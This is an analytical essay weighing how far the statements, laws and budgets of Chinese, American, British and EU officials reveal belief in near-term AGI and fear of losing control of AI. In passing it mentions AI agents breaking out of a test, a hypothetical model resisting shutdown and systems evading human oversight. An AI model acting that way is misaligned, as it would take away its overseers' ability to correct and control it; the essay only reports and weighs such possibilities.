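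This silence is more informative than most, because the agreement would have fitted Xi's line on human control and taken only a few words to add. China may have agreed in private but not wanted to publicise a limit on its military. Or Bessent, who had a reason to make the trip sound successful, may have described a friendly exchange as a commitment. His statement is better evidence that the subject came up than that Xi promised anything, for which it is weak evidence.

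Even a firm promise would leave much unresolved. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. A person can also be "involved" without being "in charge", like an officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets. A rule about weapons would not cover a civilian system that escaped its operators' control.

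### Fear, diplomacy and domestic control

Some specialists think the language reflects real worry. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called the April 2025 remarks Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns up to then, and thought the leadership recognised substantial risks from powerful models. After the July 2026 speech, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China wrote that the government was paying much more attention to AI regulation, and predicted more testing of models before release. Arcesati thought the new wording could mean that Xi had become more worried about AI behaving unpredictably, but that neither the speech nor other policy signals clearly showed concern about alignment as Western researchers understand it.

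Others emphasise what China gains from such language. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argued that as Chinese models catch up with American ones, China's leaders have more reason to show foreign audiences that China shares their concerns. Lu left open whether the change was "strategic or opportunistic". The July speech was useful diplomatically. In it, Xi criticised countries that put their own security above that of others, and offered developing countries 5,000 training places. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) reports that he spoke as China and the United States were preparing for their first government-level AI talks under Trump's administration. DW wrote that Beijing was unmistakably trying to present itself as the advocate of a new AI order.

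However, the January speech is hard to explain as diplomacy, because Xi was addressing the Politburo and the full text appeared in a Chinese journal read mainly by Party officials.

Domestic control might explain the warnings better. Arcesati warned that "control" in Chinese policy can mean political control, and a government that wants a tighter grip on its technology companies can use warnings about danger to justify it. But if "loss of control" mainly meant losing control of public opinion, Xi would presumably see AI as a threat to censorship. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, introducing its translation of Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party*, wrote that in his November 2025 remarks on online content he appeared to see AI more as a help to the Party's control of the internet than as a threat to it.

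The Party may also have in mind a danger closer to a gradual, "passive" loss of control than to a system that resists its operators. According to Arcesati, an essay in the Party's top theory journal the day before the July speech suggested a broad idea of human control that includes preserving people's judgement and power.

China's policies are only limited evidence that its leaders are very worried. Schaefer noted that Xi reaffirmed his support for open-source AI, although no government can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Lu wrote that China still placed only modest requirements on the general-purpose models underlying AI products. Xi could still worry about future systems while thinking today's are safe enough to release.

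More speeches are unlikely to settle whether Xi is seriously worried about loss of control, because a leader who was only being diplomatic would also have reason to give them. Decisions that require a sacrifice would be better evidence. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Xi is seriously worried. If Xi would have a 60 percent chance of warning about loss of control when worried and a 40 percent chance when not, hearing the warning raises the analyst's estimate only to 39 percent. Suppose instead that Beijing blocks the release of a leading Chinese model because it resisted shutdown in a test. If the chance of that were 30 percent under a worried leader and 5 percent otherwise, the estimate would rise from 30 to 72 percent.

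One such decision may be whether to restrict access to China's open-source models. Arcesati cited media reports that China might do so, but could not tell whether the motive was safety or a wish to stop foreigners acquiring Chinese technology. Restrictions that applied only abroad would suggest the aim was to keep the technology from foreigners. If they also applied at home, the tests used to decide which models to restrict would matter, since a test for banned political content has little to do with whether a model can escape its operators. The new channel with Washington could also provide evidence of Beijing's motives, because a government that cared mainly about its image would be reluctant to use it to report that a Chinese system had got out of control.

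## What serving and former officials say about beliefs inside government

Outsiders seldom learn what members of China's Politburo tell one another about AI, but American officials often give interviews within weeks of leaving office. In March 2025 Ben Buchanan, formerly Joe Biden's special adviser on AI, told the journalist Ezra Klein that systems fitting the label AGI would quite likely arrive while Donald Trump was president. Buchanan was one former adviser and some of his colleagues were less sure, so The Ezra Klein Show's title for the episode, *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025), wrongly suggests that the government had reached an official view.

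### What Biden's advisers expected

Buchanan's forecast was more cautious than the title. He defined AGI as a system that can do almost any cognitive task a human can. He said he didn't know that "we'll quite see that" in the next four years or so, but he expected something close to it.

Klein said that people in AI companies and in government had independently been telling him that AGI was about to arrive. The two groups may not have been fully independent, because Buchanan recalled that the companies' main message to the White House was that powerful AI was coming much sooner than officials thought. Buchanan had also followed the technical trends himself, but if other officials were repeating what the companies had told them, their agreement adds little evidence.

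Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had met the heads of all the leading AI companies, as well as technologists who doubted them. In the summer of 2025 he said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that very powerful AI within a couple of years was a "distinct possibility" and that governments had to plan for it, but he did not think it was certain even by 2030. His statements fit a wide range of probabilities, so it's unclear how far he and Buchanan disagreed.

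In 2022 Sullivan organised an exercise in which several agencies worked through how an AI race with China might go, according to The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*. The scenarios ranged from trade wars to real wars and "possibly even the arrival of AGI". The results are classified, and "possibly" leaves it unclear whether AGI came up at all. Even if it did, governments also rehearse events they consider unlikely, so the exercise is stronger evidence that Sullivan was paying attention to AI than that he expected AGI.

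Few of Buchanan's colleagues were paying attention that early. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025, he named only four others who arrived at the White House in 2021 with the same convictions about computing power. Most of the government was preoccupied with COVID, Afghanistan and later Ukraine.

### Trump's White House in 2025

Dean Ball worked at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from mid-April to August 2025, according to MeriTalk, and was the main drafter of Trump's AI Action Plan. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, recorded soon after he left, he said that many people he dealt with had no established way of thinking about AI. Converse's work suggests that such people would give unstable answers about AGI. Ball also said that the White House chief of staff could look only about ten days ahead. Someone in that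 job could therefore privately expect AGI by 2028 without ever holding a meeting about it.

People did not always mean the same thing by "AI" either. In *Scaling Laws*, a podcast episode recorded on his last day, Ball said that some people on the political right thought of language models, while others still thought of the algorithms that choose what social media users see (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025). Some prominent conservatives called the opening of the Action Plan "utopian" because it mentioned using AI to read ancient scrolls, which researchers had already done.

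In June 2026, Ball said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that Washington "wasn't living in that world" when he wrote the plan, meaning the world of rapid AI progress he expected. He therefore wrote it both for officials as they were and for the same officials later, once they took AGI more seriously. If he is right, most of the plan's first readers did not expect AGI soon, although Ball, its main drafter, expected AI to go well beyond it. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025 that AI would probably become generally superintelligent in five to ten years, or perhaps a little longer.

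### Control, misuse and China

Biden's senior officials talked about China far more than about losing control of AI, at least to reporters. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that every background conversation with them came back to beating China, whatever they said in public about ethics, misinformation and jobs. The reporters paraphrased them as saying "Nothing else matters." The officials may have wanted to sound tough to the press, but they had less reason to exaggerate for voters, since the reporters would not name them.

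Buchanan remembered more concern for safety. He flew to Geneva to discuss it with Chinese officials, and he listed AI accidents, alongside cyber and biological risks, among the concerns of the AI Safety Institute the administration created. He told Klein that he wanted the United States to use its lead over China to work on safety and coordination. These accounts can both be true, because an administration could talk to China about accidents while judging most of its AI policies by whether they kept America ahead.

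Sullivan had clearly thought about extinction but had not made it a priority. He sorted AI's effects into security, economics, society and "existential" questions, and called the last group too imponderable at the moment. When the host, Nathan Labenz, said that his estimate of the danger was probably higher, Sullivan insisted that he took it seriously but felt less able to say what to do about it than about cyberattacks or lost jobs. He hoped that solving those problems first would leave governments better prepared for the larger one. Labenz pointed out that this plan depends on having enough time.

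Labenz also suggested that an AI might begin improving itself beyond American control in a giant data centre in Saudi Arabia. Sullivan "very strongly" agreed that companies should not train their most advanced models in the Gulf. But he had already given another reason for limiting chip sales there, to avoid depending on the region for computing power as America had once depended on it for oil, so his agreement doesn't show that he feared runaway AI.

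Ball expected superintelligence soon but thought it unlikely that an AI would turn against humanity. He argued that a system seeking power would do better by creating economic value than by using force, and that connecting AI to enough physical equipment for a sudden takeover would take a long time. He was more worried that AI would leave most people with little useful work. It was also common for respondents to the 2026 practitioners' survey to expect superintelligence soon without fearing extinction.

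### Whether belief changed decisions

The clearest candidate for a policy shaped by belief in AGI is the Biden administration's decision in October 2022 to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Buchanan's small group pushed for it, and he gives Sullivan much of the credit for hearing them out. But Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the policy did not depend on believing in AGI. Officials had justified it by pointing to uses such as nuclear weapons and code-breaking. The group did need to believe that computing power would decide who led in AI, a view Buchanan had already argued in *Foreign Affairs* in the summer of 2020.

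Progress in AI did affect the policy later. Sullivan had described his approach as a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies. He said the arrival of large language models changed his view of which technologies to include.

Officials' beliefs about AI seem to have had very little effect on jobs policy. Klein asked what the White House had planned for workers if AI was about to replace so many of them. Buchanan said officials had consulted economists in 2023 and 2024, but more as an intellectual exercise than to make policy. He said any serious response would have needed Congress, and that officials did not expect the problem to arrive before Biden's term ended.

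The administration also required little of AI companies. According to Buchanan, the closest it came to regulation was requiring a few leading companies to share the results of their safety tests. Some chief executives estimated that this took one employee a day.

One explanation for the lack of action is that officials were less convinced at the time than Buchanan sounded in 2025. His remark to Klein that the trend had become clearer since 2023 and 2024 supports this. Another is that they believed AGI was coming but didn't know what to do about it. Buchanan argued that a person can reasonably foresee a technology without having "the 14-point plan" for 2027, and Sullivan thought it was too early to write detailed rules. If nobody knows which rule would help, an official who sees an 80 percent chance of AGI may do no more than one who sees a 20 percent chance, so the lack of action is only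 weak evidence that officials didn't expect AGI.

The Trump administration acted more drastically in June 2026, when it suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. Ball, who had left the administration ten months earlier and was guessing from outside, thought the reaction combined real security concerns with politics and a lack of knowledge about advanced AI. If he was right, officials who had never formed a view on AGI may have made one of the government's most forceful decisions about AI.

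### The Pentagon and other American agencies

White House staff agreed that the Pentagon was slow to use AI. Sullivan said it had brilliant people who saw both the promise and the risks, but that its culture and bureaucracy got in their way. When 80,000 Hours asked Ball whether AI might one day control most of the military, he replied that in his experience the government had the opposite problem of struggling to get current AI into military operations at all. But slow adoption is weak evidence of what officers believe, because an organisation can expect AGI and still be bad at buying software.

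Mark Beall was the first AI policy director at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, according to FAS's *Mark Beall, Jr*. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall (2025) told an audience of AI researchers that many people in Washington were unaware that AGI could arrive soon or discounted the possibility. He thought there might be only three years left. He partly blamed researchers who had avoided talking to the government for fear of speeding up the race. A few weeks later, in June 2025, he testified to Congress about superintelligence.

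But Beall also said that many of the legislators, officials and industry figures he spoke to were resigned to the race, saying it was too late to stop it. They presumably expect AGI, or something like it, to arrive. Washington may therefore contain one group that ignores AGI and another that has given up on preventing it, and neither would press for safety rules.

Little of the speech describes the Pentagon from the inside, despite its title. Beall recalls his office there only once, when he describes watching Xi Jinping's 2018 New Year speech and noticing a book about machine learning on the shelf behind Xi. That is evidence that Pentagon staff were watching China's interest in AI, but not that they were discussing AGI.

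Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, also thought the national security establishment was unprepared. But he considered it a strategic mistake to rely on a future "messianic" AGI instead of using the uneven breakthroughs already available, according to ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*. A poll that asked only whether the Pentagon was behind on AI would not distinguish his view from Beall's view that it was ignoring AGI.

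Buchanan thought some intelligence leaders understood AI better. He named David Cohen at the CIA, and Avril Haines and Charles Luftig at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, as people who "got this", but did not say when they expected AGI. He also feared that the intelligence agencies had since lost some of the people who understood AI best.

The evidence for other departments is even thinner. Beall co-wrote a report on the risks of advanced AI for the State Department, so somebody there wanted to know about those risks, but diplomats may not have agreed with the report. Sullivan said that a national security memorandum signed in October 2024 gave instructions on AI to the Treasury and the Commerce Department as well as to the Pentagon and the spy agencies, but he did not say what Treasury or Commerce officials thought about AGI.

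These accounts suggest that a few White House advisers took AGI seriously before most of the government did. But most of the accounts come from White House advisers, who saw their own group's discussions in detail and other agencies mainly in meetings. They could have missed an equally worried team in the Pentagon.

### The head of MI5

Serving intelligence chiefs rarely discuss loss of control in public. Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service, did so in a speech in October 2025. He first described misuse, saying that terrorists were using AI for propaganda and to research targets, and that hostile states were using it to manipulate elections and improve cyberattacks (Insurance Journal, 2025). He then warned of a possible future danger from AI systems that act on their own and "may evade human oversight and control".

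McCallum qualified this heavily, saying he would choose his words carefully because of the risk of hype and that he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios", according to LBC (2025). He also said it would be "reckless" to ignore AI's potential to cause harm. He gave no date or probability, so the speech doesn't show how likely he thought such an escape was.

McCallum distinguished loss of control from misuse more clearly than the American officials usually did. His speech, reprinted in Hull & Humber Chamber's *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (2025), also covered near-record numbers of terrorism investigations and fast-growing threats from other states. He could have left out autonomous AI without anyone noticing, so including it suggests that he or his senior staff thought it mattered.

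LBC reported that British spies had already begun work on the problem. That is stronger evidence than the speech alone, but MI5 could have a small team study a possible danger without expecting it to happen. Agencies also gain from identifying new threats, because they can then ask for more money and staff.

### What the speakers could see and what they had at stake

None of these officials is a neutral witness.

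| Speaker | What they saw first-hand | What they had at stake when they spoke |
|---|---|---|
| Jake Sullivan | Biden's national security decisions and meetings with AI companies | The reputation of the chip controls, which Trump was loosening |
| Ben Buchanan | White House AI policy from 2021 to January 2025, but never the Pentagon or a spy agency from within | The same controls and, by late 2025, advisory work for Anthropic and other companies |
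| Dean Ball | About four months in Trump's White House in 2025 | The reputation of the Action Plan and, in June 2026, a new job at OpenAI |
| Mark Beall | The Pentagon's Joint AI Center in its early years | A job lobbying Congress and the White House about AI |
| Ken McCallum | MI5, which he still led | The agency's credibility and resources |

The jobs officials take after leaving government can influence what they say, but not always in the same direction. A company that employs a former official benefits if people think its technology is powerful, but not if they think it should be illegal. Before moving to advocacy, Beall also worked for Amazon Web Services and co-founded Gladstone AI, according to Thunderbird School of Global Management's *Mark Beall*. His jobs may have made him worried, or he may have chosen them because he was already worried.

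Selection bias is probably a bigger problem. Buchanan contacted Klein because he wanted to warn people. Officials who thought AGI was decades away would have had no such reason to call, and AI podcasts would have had less reason to invite them. As in the survey of state legislators, the people most interested in the subject could be heavily over-represented, which could explain why so many former officials seem to agree with Klein.

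Hindsight may also make people sound more certain than they were. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that many ideas he had believed but couldn't prove in 2021 had come true. His 2020 article supports this for computing power, but he pointed to no similar record of when he had expected AGI. Ball's claim about writing for future readers is harder to check, because he made it almost a year after the plan came out, when it made him look far-sighted. On his last day at the White House, he had described the task as finding a path that rival coalitions could accept, though he may well have been writing for future readers too.

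Three anonymous White House officials said Ball had exaggerated his role, according to SmarterX, and Ball responded with jokes. The officials may have wanted to discredit him because he had criticised the administration. Still, if Ball was less central than he suggested, he probably heard less of what senior people thought about AGI.

Accounts of private discussions also conflict. The investor Marc Andreessen said that senior Biden officials told him in May 2024 that they would allow only two or three large companies to develop AI. Buchanan, who met him once, denied that this was the policy and recalled a conversation about start-ups and competition. Sullivan told Axios that his talk with Andreessen had been about the benefits of other countries using American AI. They may have been describing different meetings, but outsiders can't tell without notes.

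### Whether leaving office makes officials more candid

The best reply to these doubts is that former officials can say what they think. Ball told Frazier and Rozenshtein that a White House adviser who tried out ideas in public would cause "minor or potentially major incidents" and probably lose the job. Staff had to represent the president even when they disagreed. A serving adviser's silence about AGI is therefore weak evidence of disbelief, and an interview after they leave may be the first chance to learn their view.

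Even former officials can't always speak freely. Sullivan still can't describe the results of the 2022 exercise, and those who hope to return to government have reason not to embarrass old colleagues. Former officials may also misremember what happened.

Sullivan sounded no more alarmed about AI after he left office and could speak freely. A week before he left, a reporter at a press briefing asked him to name the greatest threat to American security, and he chose AI over China and Russia, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025). A few days later he warned Axios that AI could lead to catastrophe, but he added that he was not "an AI doomer", and the dangers he listed were lethal weapons, lost jobs and misinformation. By that summer he was asking people to spend less time on existential questions and more on concrete ones. He may have used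 stronger language in January to influence the incoming administration, or he may have held the same view throughout and answered different questions.

Records from the time would be better evidence than later interviews. Ball wrote himself a letter before he entered government, according to The Cognitive Revolution's notes on his June 2026 interview. If he wrote in it what he expected from AI, publishing it would show how much of his later account was hindsight.

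## Budgets, laws and strategy documents as evidence of belief

A law or a budget keeps the wording and sums it had on the day it took effect, while former officials such as Dean Ball may remember their expectations as clearer than they were. Governments also face the consequences of what they enact, so a law seems to be stronger evidence of belief than a speech. However, hundreds of people shape a budget or a defence act, and they can agree on it without sharing the same beliefs about AI.

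### From an act to a belief

Inferring a belief from a government's decision usually relies on an argument like this:

1. Governments act on what they believe.
2. This act makes sense only if the government believes X.
3. Therefore, the government believes X.

The conclusion follows, but either premise can be false. The first holds only if a government decides as one person would. A senator can get a clause into a long bill that colleagues pass for other reasons, and an agency may keep funding a programme mainly because it did so last year. Bargaining can also produce a decision that matches nobody's view. If half a cabinet wants £200 million for AI safety and the other half wants nothing, they may settle on £100 million, which doesn't reflect any minister's estimate of the danger.

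The second premise fails when another motive would lead to the same act. A government might test AI models because it fears extinction, fears hackers, or wants AI companies to open offices in its capital. The premise also doesn't distinguish between expecting an event and thinking it possible, though people insure their houses against fires they don't expect.

Like a statement, a government's action is evidence of a belief only to the extent that governments with that belief are more likely than others to take that action.

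### The Pentagon's committee on AGI

The AI Futures Steering Committee is the most direct American evidence because the law that created it names AGI. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (AGORA, 2025) gave the Secretary of Defense until 1 April 2026 to set up the committee. It must analyse the technologies that could lead to AGI "across multiple time horizons", assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, and plan how humans could override advanced systems. It must meet at least every three months, and its authority ends on 31 December 2027.

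Congress probably wouldn't have ordered this work if everyone involved thought AGI was nonsense. But a legislator who gives AGI only a 5 percent chance of arriving by 2050 could still want a forecast from the Pentagon. The section also provides no money, so the main commitment is the time of some very senior officers.

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, first proposed the committee in July 2025. His bill, U.S. Congress' *S. 2604* (2025), would have created an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reports that the compromise defense bill House and Senate negotiators published in December dropped AGI from the committee's name but kept it in the committee's duties. The negotiators may have found the term embarrassing, or too narrow for a committee that also covers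 other advanced AI.

Most members of Congress never voted on the committee separately. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, describe the annual defence act as one of the few bills that Congress has to pass. They counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in this one, many of them about adopting AI faster. A member could have voted for the act to fund a shipyard without knowing that it mentioned AGI. Advocacy groups also cared about the result. Americans for Responsible Innovation listed the committee in its *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*.

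The section is therefore good evidence that Rounds and some of the negotiators thought AGI was worth planning for. It is weak evidence about the rest of Congress, and weaker still about the Pentagon, because the order came from Congress.

### Speed and "imperfect alignment"

Three weeks after the act became law, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, issued its own strategy. In a memorandum, it told senior leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

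That sentence compares two risks without giving the size of either. Suppose one official sees a 10 percent chance that slowness will lose a war and a 5 percent chance that misaligned AI will cause an equally bad disaster. Another puts the same chances at 0.2 and 0.1 percent. Both can accept the sentence, although the first thinks an AI disaster is 50 times as likely as the second does.

The meaning of "alignment" here is also unclear, because the memorandum doesn't define it. AI researchers use the word for making a system's behaviour match what people intend, and a severe failure could lead to loss of control. But in the memorandum's section on responsible AI, the department objects to models with "ideological 'tuning'" and to companies that restrict lawful military uses, so it may have been thinking of chatbots that refuse requests.

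The memorandum's orders are more informative than the sentence. The department wants to be using the latest models within 30 days of their public release. It lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Leaders who feared that the next model might escape its operators' control would be reluctant to cut the time for checking it, unless they feared a rival's AI even more. So the orders are some evidence that the department was not very worried about losing control of models it expected to buy soon.

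They show much less about AGI, which the memorandum doesn't mention. The department expects AI to redefine military affairs "over the next decade", which is compatible with AGI in 2032 or with no AGI at all. The memorandum's classified annex could contain more.

According to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, a later naval strategy adopted the same trade-off on alignment while calling for language models and AI agents on warships. A military service has good reason to repeat its department's policy, so the naval strategy adds little evidence of what admirals believe.

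### Three decisions in June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Donald Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order under which the government asks AI companies to let it examine their most advanced models before wider release. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, a draft from May allowed the government up to 90 days of access before a company gave the model to other trusted partners. Some people in industry wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30.

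The 30 days don't reliably show how dangerous the government thinks new models are. Trump had withdrawn an earlier version of the order, saying it "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China, according to The Washington Times (2026). Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) noted that the final order doesn't compel companies to share anything. An official who thought the next model could end civilisation might have pushed for 90 compulsory days and been overruled.

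The order is better evidence of concern about hacking. Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed serious software flaws, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack. A policymaker could hold both views without believing in AGI.

Three days later Trump signed a national security memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026). It replaces the one Jake Sullivan had described and directs agencies to adopt AI faster. It also requires their AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and directs them to prioritise research on those qualities. This may look like preparation for loss of control.

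The definitions suggest a more ordinary aim. "Controllability" means being able to monitor and correct a system, which people would also want for a drone or a payroll program. "AI incident response" covers recovery from "performance degradation", data loss and data leaks. The definition includes technical malfunctions, but it isn't clear that it would cover an agent that worked extremely well and broke out of its test, as OpenAI's agents did the following month.

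Part of the memorandum concerns control by companies rather than by machines. Agencies must make sure that no supplier can disable an AI system that troops depend on, and must generally end contracts with companies that repeatedly break the memorandum's policies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* reports that many people saw the contract rule as a response to the Pentagon's legal battle with Anthropic. Like the January strategy, the memorandum doesn't mention AGI and provides for a classified annex.

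The suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models on 12 June was the most forceful of the three decisions. It restricted a major American company and upset allies, so officials probably believed something important was at stake. Barring only foreigners makes more sense as protection against theft, hacking or use by a rival army than against loss of control, because a model that could escape human control would be dangerous with American users too. The quarrel with Anthropic may also have made officials more willing to act against it. The decision is therefore fairly good evidence that officials thought the models were powerful, but weak evidence that they feared loss of control or expected AGI.

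### A Manhattan Project and a new name for AI

The strongest official language about AGI came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress but couldn't act on its own proposal. In November 2024 it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This is good evidence that the commissioners thought AGI was achievable, because nobody would sincerely propose such a race otherwise. But the commission wouldn't have had to find the money or answer for the results, and a member who expected AGI to bring a decisive military advantage might have supported the race even at a 10 percent chance of AGI arriving soon. The proposal also suggests that the commissioners feared China building AGI more than they feared the technology itself.

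When Congress legislated on AGI 13 months later, it created the steering committee instead. That doesn't show that members expected AGI later than the commissioners did, because a legislator who expected AGI by 2030 could reasonably have concluded that companies were already paying to develop it. The original Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or tens of billions in today's money, and the Pentagon planned in its January strategy to draw on "hundreds of billions" of private investment in AI.

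Official documents have since become harder to interpret. In late September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, so a program that predicts demand for hospital beds would count as Super Intelligence. Trump also called people who keep using the old term "the enemy", so officials have a reason to use the new one whatever they believe.

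The Pentagon renamed its AI office the "Super Intelligence Office" in November but said the office's mission was the same (Military AI, *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'*, 2026). Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate. A search of American budgets for "super intelligence" would find almost nothing for 2025 and perhaps billions of dollars for 2027, even if no official had changed their mind or moved any money.

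The same caution applies to the Super Intelligence Force, which the White House created to carry out an agreement with six leading AI developers. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let the industry set up a body to regulate itself (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

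### Britain's institute and Europe's code

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The change came days after JD Vance's speech in Paris, so ministers may have wanted to please Washington.

The institute continued to work on loss of control under its new name. Peter Kyle gave his Munich warning about losing control of advanced AI in the same week as the name change. In July 2025 the institute announced a £15 million fund for alignment research, and that December Baroness Lloyd still listed loss of control among the institute's concerns.

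The institute's original funding can also mislead. Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million in April 2023 for the taskforce that later became the institute. Ministers first presented the taskforce as a way to help Britain build and adopt safe AI, including its own large models. It turned towards testing for extreme risks over the next few months. Because that shift came after the announcement, the £100 million doesn't show how much Sunak was willing to spend to prevent a catastrophe.

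The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more explicit about loss of control than any of the American documents. Companies that sign it agree to assess their most advanced models for four kinds of large-scale risk: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

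The European Commission must have thought loss of control plausible enough to defend in public. But the AI Act required a code, and independent experts drafted it after consulting hundreds of companies, academics and campaigners. Yoshua Bengio helped lead the drafting, and the Commission also cited him for Ursula von der Leyen's forecast about human reasoning, so the code and the forecast may both partly reflect his influence. Companies also bear most of the cost of the assessments, so the code is little evidence of how much the Commission itself would pay to reduce the risk.

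### What a sum of money implies

Spending seems to offer something that laws don't, because one can work out how large a risk would justify it. Suppose a government spends £100 million to reduce the chance of a disaster that would cost £2 trillion, roughly two-thirds of Britain's annual output. Suppose also that the money removes 1 percent of the risk, so that a 10 percent chance would fall to 9.9 percent. If the government cares only about expected costs and benefits, the smallest risk that justifies the spending is:

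minimum risk = cost ÷ (share of the risk removed × loss) = £100 million ÷ (0.01 × £2 trillion) = 0.5 percent

If a government spends the £100 million, it must put the risk at 0.5 percent or more. At 0.1 percent, it would expect to save only £20 million, so the spending would not be worthwhile.

That result depends almost entirely on the assumed loss and effectiveness, which are both unknown. All the figures in the table are for the same £100 million.

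| Assumed loss | Share of the risk removed | Minimum risk that justifies the spending |
|---|---|---|
| £2 trillion | 1% | 0.5% |
| £2 trillion | 10% | 0.05% |
| £2 trillion | 0.1% | 5% |
| £20 trillion | 1% | 0.05% |
| £200 billion | 1% | 5% |
| £200 billion | 0.1% | 50% |

A government could therefore set the same budget whether it was nearly certain AI is safe or thought disaster was as likely as not. If the disaster is extinction, the minimum risk that would justify the budget is even lower. British transport planners value preventing one death at a little over £2 million. At £2 million each, the lives of Britain's 69 million people would be worth about £138 trillion, and a risk of about one in 14,000 would justify the £100 million.

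The programme may also have other benefits. If testing AI models brings £80 million of benefits by catching fraud and ordinary cyberattacks, preventing the disaster has to justify only the remaining £20 million, and the minimum probability falls from 0.5 to 0.1 percent. A government that wanted the programme purely for prestige might not believe the disaster could happen.

Low spending doesn't put an upper limit on how large a government thinks the risk is. A government might put the risk at 20 percent but think £100 million would remove only one part in 100,000 of it. It would then expect to save £4 million and should refuse to spend the money, even though its estimate of the risk is 40 times the minimum needed in the first example. Sullivan was in a similar but milder position when he took extinction seriously but felt unable to say what to do about it. A worried government might also spend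 little because it leaves the work to the United States, where most of the leading companies are, or because it prefers rules that cost companies money but cost the treasury very little.

### Safety spending beside capability spending

Governments spend far more on building and using AI than on making it safe. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute reported funding of £66 million a year. That June, the Treasury set aside £2 billion for the government's AI action plan, which is mainly about computing power, adoption and British AI companies. Spread evenly over four years, that would be £500 million a year, about 7.6 times the institute's budget.

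The gap between AI safety and capability funding looks much wider in the United States. For 2024, Congress allowed up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. For 2026, the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, more than 1,300 times as much. But much of the Pentagon's request is for drones and other vehicles, and the institute's funding leaves out safety research elsewhere in the government, including at the Pentagon. An accurate ratio would require budgets that separate safety from capability, and even then a test that makes an AI weapon more reliable could count as either.

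These ratios are poor evidence of belief, because computing centres cost more than the salaries of people who test models, whatever a government believes. It would be more telling if ministers had turned down a useful £50 million project that a safety institute had identified. Spending on capability is also ambiguous, since a government could buy more computing power because it expects AGI or because it wants faster weather forecasts.

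### What a government that expected AGI by 2032 would do

Another way to test the inference is to start from the belief and ask what a government that held it would do. A government that agreed with the median practitioner in the 2026 survey would see an even chance of AGI by 2032. That would give it about six years to prepare, less time than many countries take to build a nuclear power station. The table lists some steps it might take.

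| Possible step | What governments have done | Another reason to take the step |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for AGI's arrival | Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee | To keep watch on China |
| Examine new models before release | The United States asks companies for up to 30 days of access | To find software flaws before hackers do |
| Protect leading models from theft | Trump told agencies to form partnerships with willing companies | To stop industrial spying |
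| Make companies assess loss of control | The EU included it in a voluntary code | To complete a code that the AI Act required |
| Gain the power to halt a dangerous model | British MPs found that their government has no such power, and Congress hasn't passed the AI Kill Switch Act | To limit cyberattacks by people |
| Prepare taxes and benefits for mass job losses | Biden's advisers consulted economists but made no policy | To prepare for ordinary automation |

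Governments have gone furthest with steps that they also have good reasons unrelated to AGI to take. Preparing public finances for a world with much less paid work would be the hardest step to explain without AGI. About two-fifths of British government revenue comes from income tax and national insurance, most of it paid on wages. A treasury that saw an even chance of AGI by 2032 would have strong reason to plan for losing much of that money. The American directives, the British institute's budget and the EU code contain no such plan.

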